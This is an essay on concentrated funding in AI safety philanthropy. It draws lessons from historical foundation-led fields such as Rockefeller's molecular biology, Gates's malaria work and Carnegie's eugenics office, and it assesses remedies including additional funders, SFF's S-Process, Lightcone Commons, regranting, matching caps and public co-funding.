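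In 1934 the trustees reviewed the foundation's programs, and Fosdick asked Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, to lead the assessment of Weaver's program. Flexner warned that a planned program would shut out some research and tempt scientists to change their work to get grants. He also doubted that mathematicians and physicists should have so much say over biology. Another adviser, the biochemist Henry Dakin, wanted less planning and more freedom for individual talent. Some trustees worried instead that the foundation was neglecting the Depression, and one wanted to move much of the money to the study of crime.

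Fosdick acknowledged that a foundation's money gave it "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour", but he kept Weaver's program. The trustees' spending cuts strengthened Weaver's position because they fell on the grants he did not control. The criticism still had some effect. After David Edsall, a sympathetic trustee, found some of the claims for the program too optimistic, Fosdick told Weaver to be more skeptical of his own plans. In 1937 the foundation moved sex biology and hormone research, the probable targets of Edsall's doubts, to another division.

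When Weaver's program ended in 1951, its grantees lost their patron, but larger ones were arriving. The program's early results had encouraged government and industry to fund molecular biology on a larger scale, and Weaver himself planned the foundation's move into agriculture.

### Did Rockefeller direct the science or follow it?

Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, credits the foundation with establishing the new field "almost singlehandedly." Historians disagree about how much credit or blame the foundation deserves.

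The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard account in 1982. She argued that the Rockefeller Foundation had helped physicists bring their techniques into biology, which sped up the study of life at the molecular level. But in her view this did little to create molecular biology as a discipline, which emerged around the 1960s, when governments were paying for much more of the research. Four other historians published replies (García Deister, 2011, *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*).

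Lily Kay gives the foundation a larger role. In *The Molecular Vision of Life*, she argues that the foundation and scientists at the California Institute of Technology steered biology towards a vision they shared. Kohler also thinks Weaver changed biology, but in a later book he writes that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines.

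This dispute is partly about what "molecular biology" means. The term can refer to the use of physical instruments to study the molecules of life, which grew in the 1930s with a lot of Rockefeller money. It can also refer to a discipline with its own theories and identity, which mostly developed later. The foundation could have done a great deal for the use of instruments and little for the discipline.

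It is unclear whether scientists would have done the same work anyway. Kohler shows that Weaver's basic idea was already common. Geneticists expected the next big advance to come from chemistry, and chemists were promoting biology as a subject full of opportunities. But Weaver also supported people whom the leaders of biochemistry would probably not have chosen, and the program produced a new generation of biochemists.

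In his 1936 report, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the money had paid for more research without changing the kind of research done, even though he had every reason to claim success. He thought the program's main value lay in a few projects that would not have happened without it. A historian could test his judgment by tracking similar scientists he turned down to see how many took up the same methods with other money.

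### Ford's six years in the behavioral sciences

The Ford Foundation left its field much sooner. Its Behavioral Sciences Division, which supported research on how people act, opened in 1951 under Bernard Berelson and closed in 1957, the year he left for the University of Chicago. According to Empire ADC's *Ford Foundation records, Behavioral Sciences Division, Office Files of Bernard Berelson, 1951-1966*, the division made 218 grants to 85 institutions, worth nearly $24 million in total, or about $110,000 per grant on average.

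Ford was probably the largest funder of this work. Science for the People's *Ford Foundation and Social Control*, a hostile account, says that no other institution, including the federal government, spent as much, and that for a time private foundations were the only source of grants. But *The Constitution of Behavioralism* lists the Rockefeller Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, the Russell Sage Foundation and numerous federal agencies among other supporters of the behavioral approach in political science. Scholars whom Ford rejected could apply elsewhere, at least by the end of the period.

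The behavioral approach, which studied how voters and officials actually behave, often with surveys and statistics, became one of the most influential in political science. *The Ford Foundation and the rise of behavioralism in political science* (2012) uses the archives of Ford and one of its main grantees, the University of California, Berkeley, to argue that Ford encouraged the approach when few political scientists had adopted it. It also argues that many political scientists have since understated or ignored Ford's role. The archival record is good evidence that Ford's money sped up the spread of the approach, but weaker evidence that the money was necessary, because several other funders were also backing it.

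In early 1957 Berelson sent the anthropologist Margaret Mead a short list of possible fellowship recipients and encouraged her to critique it. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Mead challenged the list even though Ford had supported her own work the year before. So at least one grantee felt free to disagree with the funder. But she did so in a private letter, at his request. She was also among the most famous anthropologists in the world, and a junior researcher might have answered differently.

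The approach survived the closure, probably because most of the people using it worked at universities. A professor who loses a foundation grant may have to drop a project but usually keeps a salary and students, whereas the staff of an independent AI safety group may lose their jobs.

Ford also paid for a center in California, now part of Stanford University, where behavioral scientists could spend a year on their own research. Frank Stanton, a broadcasting executive who chaired the center's board, recalled in an interview published by the Columbia University Oral History Research Office (2006) that Ford's Rowan Gaither had once called it the most successful venture in the foundation's history. Both men had helped create the center, so they were hardly neutral, but it did give scholars time without tying them to Ford's choice of topics.

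### Many sponsors and one course for judges

Law and economics applies economic analysis to legal rules. Under this approach, for example, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative foundation, was one of the field's main patrons. It closed in 2005, as its founder had intended.

The movement's best-studied program is a two-week economics course for federal judges that the legal scholar Henry Manne started in 1976. Tech Deeps' *Manne seminars* (2019) names Olin among the course's funders. According to Naked Capitalism's *Ruling for the Rich* (2026), Manne had more than 200 conservative sponsors, including large companies that were also paying for campaigns against regulation. The sponsors broadly agreed with each other and a single organizer ran the course, so the judges did not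 hear 200 independent opinions, even though an HHI based on that many funders might be low.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured the course's effects. Almost half of all federal judges attended it between 1976 and 1999. The organizers admitted judges in order of application, and for about the first decade there were more applicants than places, so judges had limited control over when they went. Ash and colleagues could therefore compare judges who had attended with judges who would attend later. They did this within the same court and year, because courts assign cases more or less at random.

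After the course, appeals court judges used more economic language in their opinions and became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. This effect was smaller for drug crimes, where it could have been due to chance. That fits what the course taught, since one of its lecturers, Milton Friedman, argued for legalizing drugs.

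The result for the agencies is less certain than it looks because, in three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges' votes had begun to shift before they attended. Some may have signed up because they were already changing their minds. Ash and colleagues also used a smaller set of cases that other researchers had classified by hand as liberal or conservative. Their lowest estimate from that set was a shift of 5 points in economic cases. If 40% of appeals judges attended, that shift would raise conservative voting across the courts by 2 points, a tenth of the 20-point rise between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

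Federal judges serve for life, so they did not need to please Manne's sponsors to keep their jobs. The course seems to have changed their decisions mainly by persuading them, though the organizers also paid for a beachside hotel and kept inviting judges to later events. Jacobin's *Right-Wing Economics Courses Are Molding the US Judiciary* (2025) presents the findings as evidence of conservative influence. Others think the judges learned to weigh the costs of their rulings. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal, praised the course warmly. The study can't show whether the decisions improved.

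The lecturers included liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson. But George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that Manne confined them to topics far from their own work, and that a liberal teaching supply and demand was "hardly dangerous." A donor-backed program can therefore invite people who disagree with it and still teach one point of view.

This is some of the best evidence that donor-backed training can change how experts decide. It bears on AI safety because Coefficient funds much of the field's training, although mid-career judges differ from students choosing a career. A program such as MATS could run a similar test by randomly assigning successful applicants to cohorts, then comparing the views of those who had finished with those of applicants still waiting.

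Law and economics has broadened since Manne's course. Ash and colleagues note that the field has become much more empirical and more open to research on how people depart from rational choice, so a course based on recent work would be quite different. By the time of this change, the subject was secure in law schools, where scholars could revise the ideas early donors had paid to spread.

### The Gates Foundation and malaria

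The Gates Foundation changed malaria research quickly after it began making large health grants. Walgate reports in *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health* that in the foundation's early years, three experts made the key recommendations on about $550 million a year for global health. On their recommendation, the foundation gave $40 million to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine for malaria work, when the school usually considered $1–2 million a large grant.

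Arata Kochi, who ran the malaria program at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained about the Gates Foundation's growing dominance in a memo to his director general. In *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*, McNeil (2008) reported that Kochi considered the foundation's money crucial but thought it could have "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences". Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked to that of others in the group. He argued that this gave them an interest in protecting each other's work and made independent reviews hard to get. He also feared that the foundation would take over the WHO's role in setting policy.

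Tadataka Yamada, who ran the Gates Foundation's global health program, denied that the foundation held scientists captive and said that it encouraged outside review. His reply answers the claim that the foundation controlled its grantees, but Kochi's complaint did not depend on control. If most of the qualified reviewers get money from the same foundation, they may go easy on each other even if nobody asks them to. The foundation could have answered that point by showing that reviewers without Gates money reached similar conclusions.

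Kochi's memo became public because the New York Times obtained it. He held a senior post at a United Nations agency, so he risked less by writing it than a scientist on a Gates grant would have.

After David McCoy and colleagues published a critical analysis of the Gates Foundation's grants, several recipients of its malaria grants defended the foundation in the Lancet letter *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They disclosed their funding and argued that the analysis had undercounted poorer countries, partly because it ignored money that the original recipients passed on to others. The objection is fair, since a grant to a London university may pay for work in Africa. But outsiders could not tell whether the defense was sincere or self-interested, which was the problem Kochi had described.

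The foundation, a dominant funder, also changed the goal of malaria research, which broadened the field. In 2007 Melinda Gates said that any goal short of eradicating malaria meant accepting it. Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria* reports that health organizations had been cautious about eradication until then, but that the goal went on to shape every aspect of malaria work. Researchers put more effort into vaccines and drugs that stop the disease from spreading. They also paid more attention to a form of malaria common in Asia and South America that can lie dormant in the body and return, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*.

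Many experts doubted that eradication was possible within decades. Kochi accused the foundation of pressing scientists to follow its approach and thought the money would do more good if spent on things like mosquito nets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008). Concern about independence lasted, and Kettley (2023), in *International Research and Philanthropy*, lists a conflict of interest between the foundation and its evaluation policy among the ethical problems of malaria research.

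The Gates Foundation plans to operate until 2045, so nobody knows yet what will happen to the field when it leaves. Public money may not fill the gap. In *Q&A*, an interview about American cuts to malaria programs, the researcher Jane Carlton calls the end of the President's Malaria Initiative "catastrophic" and cites a forecast of 160,000 additional deaths a year.

### Carnegie and the Eugenics Record Office

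The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization, supported a program in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The program was wrong from the start. Carnegie began funding the zoologist Charles Davenport in 1902, and he went on to lead eugenics research. From 1910 the Harriman family, who had made their fortune in railroads, paid for the Eugenics Record Office on Long Island. Carnegie took over the office in 1918, along with an endowment from the Harrimans.

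Harry Laughlin, a former school superintendent, ran the Eugenics Record Office for all 29 years it existed. He used its family records to argue before Congress for limits on immigration. He also wrote a model law for compulsory sterilization, which more than 30 states adopted and which Nazi Germany drew on in 1933. Later reviews found that Laughlin had badly misrepresented what the records showed.

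According to the office's own accounts, in DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (6)*, it cost only a little over $1 million in total, and Carnegie had paid very little of this after income from the Harriman endowment. Carnegie may have had less reason to examine a program that cost it so little. But most of the damage came from the laws the office promoted, so its budget was a poor guide to how much oversight it needed.

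More funders probably would not have stopped the eugenics work. Carnegie Science's *Statement on Eugenics Research* acknowledges that mainstream American scientists openly supported eugenics, so other foundations would probably have heard the same advice. Weaver, at Rockefeller, asked in 1934 whether genetics could one day be used to breed "superior men". Two patrons had already paid for the office, and neither corrected the other.

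Outside review eventually worked. In 1935 a panel that Carnegie had convened concluded that the research had no scientific merit. Carnegie's next president, Vannevar Bush, forced Laughlin to retire and closed the office at the end of 1939, which was 37 years after the first grant to Davenport. Some of the sterilization laws lasted decades longer.

For AI safety, this case suggests reviewing long-running programs even when they are cheap and respected, especially those that try to change the law. The reviewers should include people who don't share the program's assumptions, and somebody should have the power to act on their findings.

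### What the lasting fields had in common

| Patron and field | Patron's position | Who chose the work | Main objection | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller, molecular biology, 1933–51 | A leading early funder | One officer with a plan | Grants would steer scientists | Government and industry paid more |
| Ford, behavioral sciences, 1951–57 | Probably the largest funder | A small division | Foundations had too much leverage | Universities kept the approach |
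| Olin and others, law and economics, from the 1970s | One of many sponsors | For the judges' course, its organizer | The teaching favored business | Law schools kept the field and broadened it |
| Gates, malaria, from about 2000 | Dominant in research by 2008 | At first, three expert advisers | Reviewers were not independent | Gates is still funding it |
| Carnegie, eugenics, 1902–39 | Main funder, with the Harrimans | The program's own leaders | The research had no merit | Carnegie closed the office |

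The three fields that outlived their patrons had a base in universities. University posts gave researchers an income that did not depend on the patron, and students who might disagree with them. This helps explain how law and economics could broaden after its early donors promoted a narrower version. Biophysics lacked such posts in the 1930s, and Weaver noted that able young physicists avoided the subject, even when it interested them, because it offered little chance of a permanent job.

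Molecular biology also gained public funding before Rockefeller withdrew. Public agencies usually spread decisions over many reviewers, and their budgets can be far larger than a foundation's. But the cuts to American malaria programs show that a government can withdraw funding as suddenly as a private donor, so a field that replaces one dominant funder with another is still fragile.

A field can outlast its patron without becoming more varied. The behavioral approach lasted partly because it became so influential in political science, and Ford's critics would count that influence as a loss of variety. Law and economics offers the clearest evidence that a field became more varied after its patron left, but even that evidence comes from a general description of the scholarship rather than a measurement.

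AI safety donors could create more university posts themselves. If it takes $5 million to endow a professorship, 20 of them would cost $100 million, or a tenth of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. The professors could criticize Coefficient without risking their salaries. But universities hire slowly, and a donor who expects transformative AI within two years would get little from a post designed to last for generations. Permanent posts would also commit money to paying people whose research might stop being useful.

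All of these cases are famous, and most are famous because the field succeeded, so they are a poor guide to a new patron's chances. Suppose foundations tried to build 100 fields and ten flourished. If eight of the ten successes and 72 of the 90 failures had a single strong-minded officer like Weaver, the share with such an officer would be 80% in both groups. Having one would have made no difference, but it would seem to help if we looked only at the successes.

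Historians rarely write about fields that never formed, so nobody knows how often fields shaped by one patron last. A researcher could use foundation archives to list every area in which one foundation was once the largest funder, including those it later abandoned, and check how many still had researchers, other funders and competing approaches 20 years after it left.

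## Choosing among ways to spread funding decisions

Donors can spread funding decisions without creating another funder like Coefficient Giving. For example, they can give several people separate budgets or let outside evaluators compete to direct their money. These are quick ways to find projects that a single office would miss, but they do little to protect an organization that would close if its main donor left. That organization needs another donor with a large budget or a longer commitment from its current one.

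| Remedy | What it helps with most | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second large funder | Neglected work, fragility and fear of the main funder | Scarce staff and years of growth | It hires people who think like the first funder's staff |
| Several evaluators for the same donors | Neglected work | Evaluators' time | Whoever runs the process blocks the results |
| Regranting | Small and new projects | Less checking of each grant | Regrantors fund people they know |
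| A pooled fund with no dominant donor | Fragility | Constant fundraising | One team still makes every choice |
| Matching grants and caps | Dependence on one donor | Slower growth | One donor's money matches itself |
| Longer commitments | Fragility and fear of the funder | Less money free for new work | Budgets become too big for anyone else to cover |
| Written criteria | Unexplained rejections | Staff time | Applicants chase points |
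| Public co-funding | Dependence on philanthropy | Narrow eligibility | Political conditions |

### Would two Coefficient Givings be better than one?

In July 2026 Jack Lewars compared a 2027 in which Coefficient Giving is twice its present size with one in which there are two funders of its present size. He prefers two funders, because one program officer's mistake would be less likely to close an organization, and a scandal at one funder would leave the other intact. He also thinks that people in separate organizations correct each other's errors better than the same people in one office, and that the right way to judge a $100 million grant is almost never right for a $100,000 one.

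Who distributes new money would greatly affect measured concentration. Suppose somebody adds $1 billion to what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. If Coefficient distributes it, Coefficient's share rises from 54% to 70% and the HHI rises to about 5,100. If a new funder distributes it, that funder and Coefficient each have 35% and the HHI falls to about 2,600.

Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, so he expects money from new AI fortunes to sit unspent if donors send it all to the same places. This limit would constrain new funders even more. A foundation that starts at $50 million a year and doubles annually doesn't reach $1 billion until its fifth year of growth. Longview, if it moves $200 million in 2026, would get there in its third year at the same growth rate. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years should therefore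 treat the proposal as a case for enlarging existing mid-sized funders, which Lewars also recommends.

Lewars grants several objections. New foundations may poach Coefficient's senior staff and make worse grants at first. They would lose economies of scale and have to spend time coordinating to avoid funding the same work. More funders would also give a harmful project more chances to find a backer. Lewars replies that there is only enough money for perhaps fifteen large funders, far fewer than a hundred.

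Fifteen funders is still a lot if each can act alone. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, that each funder independently has a 10% chance of backing a harmful project and a 60% chance of rejecting a good one. Going from one funder to two cuts the good project's chance of getting nothing from 60% to 36% and raises the harmful project's chance of getting money from 10% to 19%. Going from five to fifteen cuts the first chance by less than 8 percentage points and raises the second by 38. The second funder is therefore worth much more than the fifteenth, which makes Lewars's title easier to defend than his reply.

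Lewars's historical example is Warren Buffett, who in 2006 pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting a similar foundation. Buffett has since excluded the Gates Foundation from his legacy and, in 2026, from his mid-year giving. Nobody knows whether a separate Buffett foundation would have made better grants, but a funder that relies on a second donor can lose that donor even after a public pledge.

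### Would new foundations hire from the same circle?

Some AI safety funders already draw on the same people. Manifund reports that Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who used to run Coefficient's technical safety grants, is on the advisory board of the Schmidt Sciences program.

The value of adding a second funder depends on which harm a donor wants to reduce. By the formula used earlier for correlated errors, two funders whose errors correlate at 0.7 are worth about 1.2 independent opinions, and two whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth about 1.5. A second funder staffed from the same circle as the first therefore adds little new judgment, but it still gives grantees somewhere else to go if they annoy the first funder or if it runs out of money.

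Lewars points out that about 260,000 aid workers recently lost their jobs, and that many capable people have had no contact with effective altruism. Many of these people know how to check a budget or build an organization, but few could judge an interpretability proposal, so they would add most in policy, training and support for new groups. A new foundation could test candidates by asking them to rank 20 old proposals before an interview. It could then favor people who give good reasons for disagreeing with the existing funders, since a candidate who reproduces Coefficient's ranking would help evaluate more grants without making funding decisions more varied.

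### How SFF turns opinions into grants

SFF spreads decisions among people who don't own the money. Its main method, the S-Process, works like this:

1. An applicant fills in a form that also requests a quick "speculation grant". Winning one guarantees a place in the round. Recommenders can add other applicants but rarely do.
2. Recommenders skim all the applications and investigate some of them.
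3. For each applicant they rate, they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how fast the value falls in between.
4. They read each other's notes, argue, and revise their numbers.
5. The donors rate the recommenders in the same way, setting how valuable it would be to let each one direct a first dollar and then more.
6. Software hands out the money in small steps. Each step goes to the recommender whom the donor rates highest at that point, who passes it to the applicant that he or she rates highest. Ratings fall as money arrives, so the next step may go elsewhere.
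7. The donors look at the results and can adjust them.

Suppose three recommenders each direct $1 million, and one of them loves a theoretical project that the other two consider useless. A majority vote would give the project nothing, but under the S-Process it could get up to $1 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also creates an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's ratings, which favors projects that many people like moderately. In SFF's published results for 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the Freedom Track's recommenders and nothing from the average, while FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average. Using only averages might have left MIRI with nothing, and using only individual favorites would have given FAR.AI much less.

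### What happened in SFF's 2026 round

The 2026 main round had six recommenders in a Main Track and three in each of two specialized tracks. The Freedom Track was for projects that use AI to protect freedom and prevent concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track was for projects that use AI to empower the disempowered. All twelve recommenders could consider every eligible application.

| Source of recommendation | Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimate ($m) | Recommended ($m) |
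|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Average of all recommenders | none | 10.40 |
| **Total** | **14–28** | **63.13** |

The money went to 115 grants. Jaan Tallinn supplied $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million.

The Freedom Track's total was about eight times the top of its estimate, but projects about freedom probably didn't receive half the money. In 2025, when the track also far exceeded its estimate, SFF explained that recommenders had often funded applications outside their own track. Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million that year, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million. If SFF counted the same way in 2026, the $31.22 million is the total that the track's three recommenders directed to applications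 in any track.

Those three directed an average of about $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million for each Main Track recommender. The donors may have trusted them more, and the three may also have set their curves to keep assigning value at higher amounts. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by one of the Main Track recommenders, describes a colleague who initially rated every dollar beyond $1.7 million as worthless for every applicant, then changed some of those ratings after an objection. Small choices in the software can therefore move millions of dollars, and applicants can't predict those choices.

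Even so, the round's funding decisions were less concentrated than its sources of money. If recommenders within each track directed equal amounts, and each gets a twelfth of the credit for the average, the HHI is about 1,200, equivalent to eight equal decision-makers. Assuming equal amounts is the most generous choice, because any inequality within a track would reduce the equivalent number of decision-makers. The donors' HHI is about 5,000, equivalent to two equal donors.

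SFF told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, so equal attention to each of the roughly 200 applications would have allowed nine minutes apiece. *SFF is very suboptimal* also complained of faulty software, a form so long that recommenders often relied on AI summaries, and a five-month wait between the deadline and the decisions. Staff at Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and that over $8 million in quick grants had gone out in April and May. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, a four-time recommender broadly agreed with the criticisms and thought the process "was clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, but still took a positive view of SFF overall.

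Another problem arose after the recommenders had finished. The corporation's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the corporation had not processed some grants they had recommended. The S-Process is supposed to let one convinced recommender fund a project that others dislike, but it loses much of that advantage if the operator can refuse the grant at the end. Donors can refuse too, as John Wentworth's withdrawn grant shows.

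SFF responded by consulting a panel of nine outside organizations on disputed grants. SFF says that earlier messages wrongly described this advisory panel as able to approve or veto grants. The four publicly named members are the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and CHAI, a research center. The first three received SFF money in 2025. Panel members may know the field well, but they are also judging groups that compete with them for grants. SFF could reduce this conflict of interest by naming all nine, publishing how many disputed grants each opposed, and excluding members from cases involving close competitors.

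### Lightcone Commons

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a revised version of the S-Process in which donors can follow an evaluator, fund projects directly, or bring their own evaluators. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, a donor with $10 million might be willing to give a project up to $150,000, and a donor with $5 million up to $90,000. They would split the first $90,000 two to one, and the donor with $10 million would pay the remaining $60,000.

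The changes to the process address the main complaints about SFF's 2026 round. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, applicants don't need a quick grant first, and there are no special tracks. No participant can block another's grant, although Habryka can refuse to handle a payment through his own organization. The process may also become much faster, because the organizers aim to run a round every month.

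The system has weaknesses. Habryka chooses the evaluators, except those whom donors bring, so the system depends heavily on his view of who has good judgment. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. The organizers expect $45 million in the first round, so evaluators could receive up to $900,000 in total, or $60,000 each if all fifteen direct equal amounts. Payment lets busy people take the work seriously, but a percentage rewards them for recommending what donors already like. A flat fee for a fixed amount of work would remove that incentive. Lightcone Commons had not published its first grants by 1 November, so it is too early to say whether the evaluators found projects that SFF and Coefficient had missed.

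### Regranting

Regranting spreads decisions further because each regrantor can spend a budget without anyone else's agreement. From January 2026 to 1 November, regrantors and other donors on Manifund gave $7.05 million to about 167 projects, an average of $42,000 each. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads a $500,000 fund that mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within a week.

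SFF's speculators, the roughly 40 people who make its quick grants, do this on a larger scale. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program started. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses them, and they are supposed to consider Tallinn's priorities, so they are more likely to disagree about individual projects than about what the money is for.

Regranting suits projects that are too small or urgent for weeks of investigation. The usual danger is favoritism, since a regrantor who doesn't need a committee's approval can fund friends. Manifund limits this by publishing its grants. Small budgets also limit the damage from a bad choice, though not when the project itself could do serious harm. Requiring a second regrantor to agree in those cases would add only a few days. When there are many applications and they are hard to rank, the partial lotteries that some science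 funders use would also protect against favoritism.

Lightcone Commons rewards grantors who quickly fund projects that its evaluators later support. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 of the new money refills the grantor's budget. A grantor who starts with $400,000 and gets back three quarters of everything spent can eventually grant $1.6 million, while one who gets back a quarter can grant only about $530,000. The refill rule penalizes grantors who fund projects the evaluators overlook. A donor who wants to support unusual projects would do better to refill some budgets according to the projects' results a year or two later.

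### Pooled funds, matching and caps

The Astralis Foundation pools money from multiple donors but has a single team choose the grants, roughly the reverse of SFF. No donor dominates the pool, so grantees are less exposed to one person's change of mind. But the team takes no unsolicited proposals, and having multiple donors doesn't help someone whose work the team dislikes. Astralis expects to raise about $100 million in 2026, which makes it large enough to be a main funder for many groups in Europe and Asia.

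Funders can also change how much each grantee depends on them. Coefficient Giving, for example, has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage other donors. A cap on the main donor's share can have a similar effect. If an organization lets its main donor supply at most a fraction c of its income, each outside dollar allows this many dollars from the main donor:

c / (1 − c)

A funder that caps its share of a grantee's income at one half can give one dollar for each outside dollar, as described earlier, while a cap of one third allows it to give only 50 cents. But a sudden cap can shrink the organization it is meant to protect. If a laboratory gets $7 million from its main donor and $3 million from others, a 50% cap would cut the main donor's grant to $3 million and the laboratory's income by 40%, unless others gave more. The funder could instead lower its share by five percentage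 points a year and help the grantee find other donors in the meantime.

SFF has offered matching pledges since 2025, when they made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended. Its software raised the ratings of applicants who accepted a pledge, to account for the outside money the pledge might attract. *SFF is very suboptimal* suggests that most recommenders probably didn't understand how this worked in 2026 and that several probably left the settings at their default values. Lightcone Commons gives matching pledges no special treatment.

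A match attracts new money only if the other donor would otherwise have given less. A commenter on Habryka's announcement, who had received a matching pledge from SFF, pointed out that a grantee could also use a Coefficient grant funded by Moskovitz to claim matching money that Moskovitz gives through Lightcone Commons. Matching rules should therefore trace each gift to its original donor and exclude gifts from the donor who funds the match.

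### Longer commitments and written criteria

A longer commitment gives a grantee time to replace a donor and makes it safer to publish something the donor dislikes. Coefficient already makes large grants for two or three years, but many grantees have no promise about how their funding will end. A funder could guarantee every established grantee a final year at half its previous grant. If Coefficient gave $1 billion a year and declined to renew a tenth of it, this would cost $50 million, or 5% of its budget. The guarantee would be a poor use of money for a group that had failed badly or broken its agreement, so the funder would have to write down exceptions in advance.

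Jason Green-Lowe proposes that AI safety funders publish criteria and weights similar to those in the homelessness competitions he refereed, score each application, and tell applicants the results. A grantmaker could overrule the score but would have to explain why. In the homelessness competitions, a program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the parts that couldn't be counted.

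Some funders do part of this. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those with an average score above a threshold, but did not say what earned a point. Green-Lowe could not have learned from either funder's criteria how many meetings with congressional staff his group needed to hold.

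One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that groups would respond to such a target by holding pointless meetings. He answers that a funder can score the quality of meetings too. Scoring quality works better for shelters than for research, because a judge can inspect a bed, while experts disagree about whether an alignment paper has made anyone safer. Green-Lowe also doesn't address the danger that if the funder with most of the money publishes one scoring system, every applicant will have a reason to design projects around it, which could narrow the field.

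One version of his proposal avoids this by having funders who value a range of views let each grantmaker publish separate criteria. Applicants could then see what each grantmaker wants and who might support an unusual idea. Coefficient could try this in one area and have two people score the same applications with and without the written criteria. If the criteria don't bring their scores closer together, the main benefit is clearer feedback.

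### Public and mixed money

Governments can bring in reviewers whom philanthropists didn't choose. AI Forge, a joint program of the American defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), funds work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its awards are about $1.5 million for one year. The program is a serious alternative for a professor whose idea Coefficient has rejected. But only American universities can lead projects, so it doesn't help most independent laboratories or advocacy groups, and one year of funding is too short to make anyone secure. The NSF's recent grant terminations also show that public money can come with political risks.

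The UK Alignment Project mixes public and private money. Its backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The organizers have not published how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether any one backer dominates the funding. Some backers build the AI systems being studied, so the project needs conflict-of-interest safeguards as well as public reviewers.

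An earlier pool shows how a fund's independence can weaken over time. The AI Safety Fund raised over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The four companies had founded the Forum, but an outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over when Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing. Donors to a mixed fund should therefore agree at the start on who will replace an independent manager.

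### Checking for the same donor twice

Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, and Tallinn also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), its speculators and part of Lightcone Commons. Similar overlap existed in 2023, when Tallinn was the largest donor to both SFF and Lightspeed Grants, an earlier program that Habryka's organization ran. SFF noted that the two had similar applicants and donors but different recommenders.

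A laboratory can have less protection against losing a donor than its list of funders suggests. Suppose it gets $1 million each from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons. If Good Ventures paid for the whole Coefficient grant, and the other two grants reflect the donors' shares of each round, about 52% of that $3 million comes from Moskovitz and Tuna and another 25% from Tallinn. These percentages are based on the amounts Moskovitz and Tallinn were tentatively planning to give when Lightcone Commons launched, and the $45 million it now expects to distribute.

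It has still persuaded three sets of evaluators, which is worth something, though the sets overlap. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, two of SFF's nine named recommenders in 2025, are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Conversely, separate donors can follow the same advice. If the other donors Coefficient advises all accept its recommendations, they add little variety of judgment. Before counting a new channel as an alternative, a grantee or donor should find out whose money it is and who will read the application.

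### Matching the remedy to the size of the donor

A donor with $1 million a year can pay for work that large funders overlook, but can't replace anyone's main funder. Three or four first grants of about $250,000 would use most or all of the budget. The donor could choose the grants personally, give the money to a regrantor, or start from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists projects that recommenders would have supported if more money had been available. Using the list saves time but repeats the fund's judgments, so it suits a donor who trusts them. Lightcone Commons is another option, and Habryka estimates that a donor without a trusted evaluator needs about ten hours to decide whom to follow.

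A donor giving $50 million a year could provide just over half the income of nine organizations that each spend $10 million. This would reduce fragility more than adding a little to the budgets of a hundred groups. At the field's present ratio of money to grantmakers, one or two people would handle the whole amount. Hiring four grantmakers, two of them from outside the usual circle, would cost more but make decisions depend less on one person's taste.

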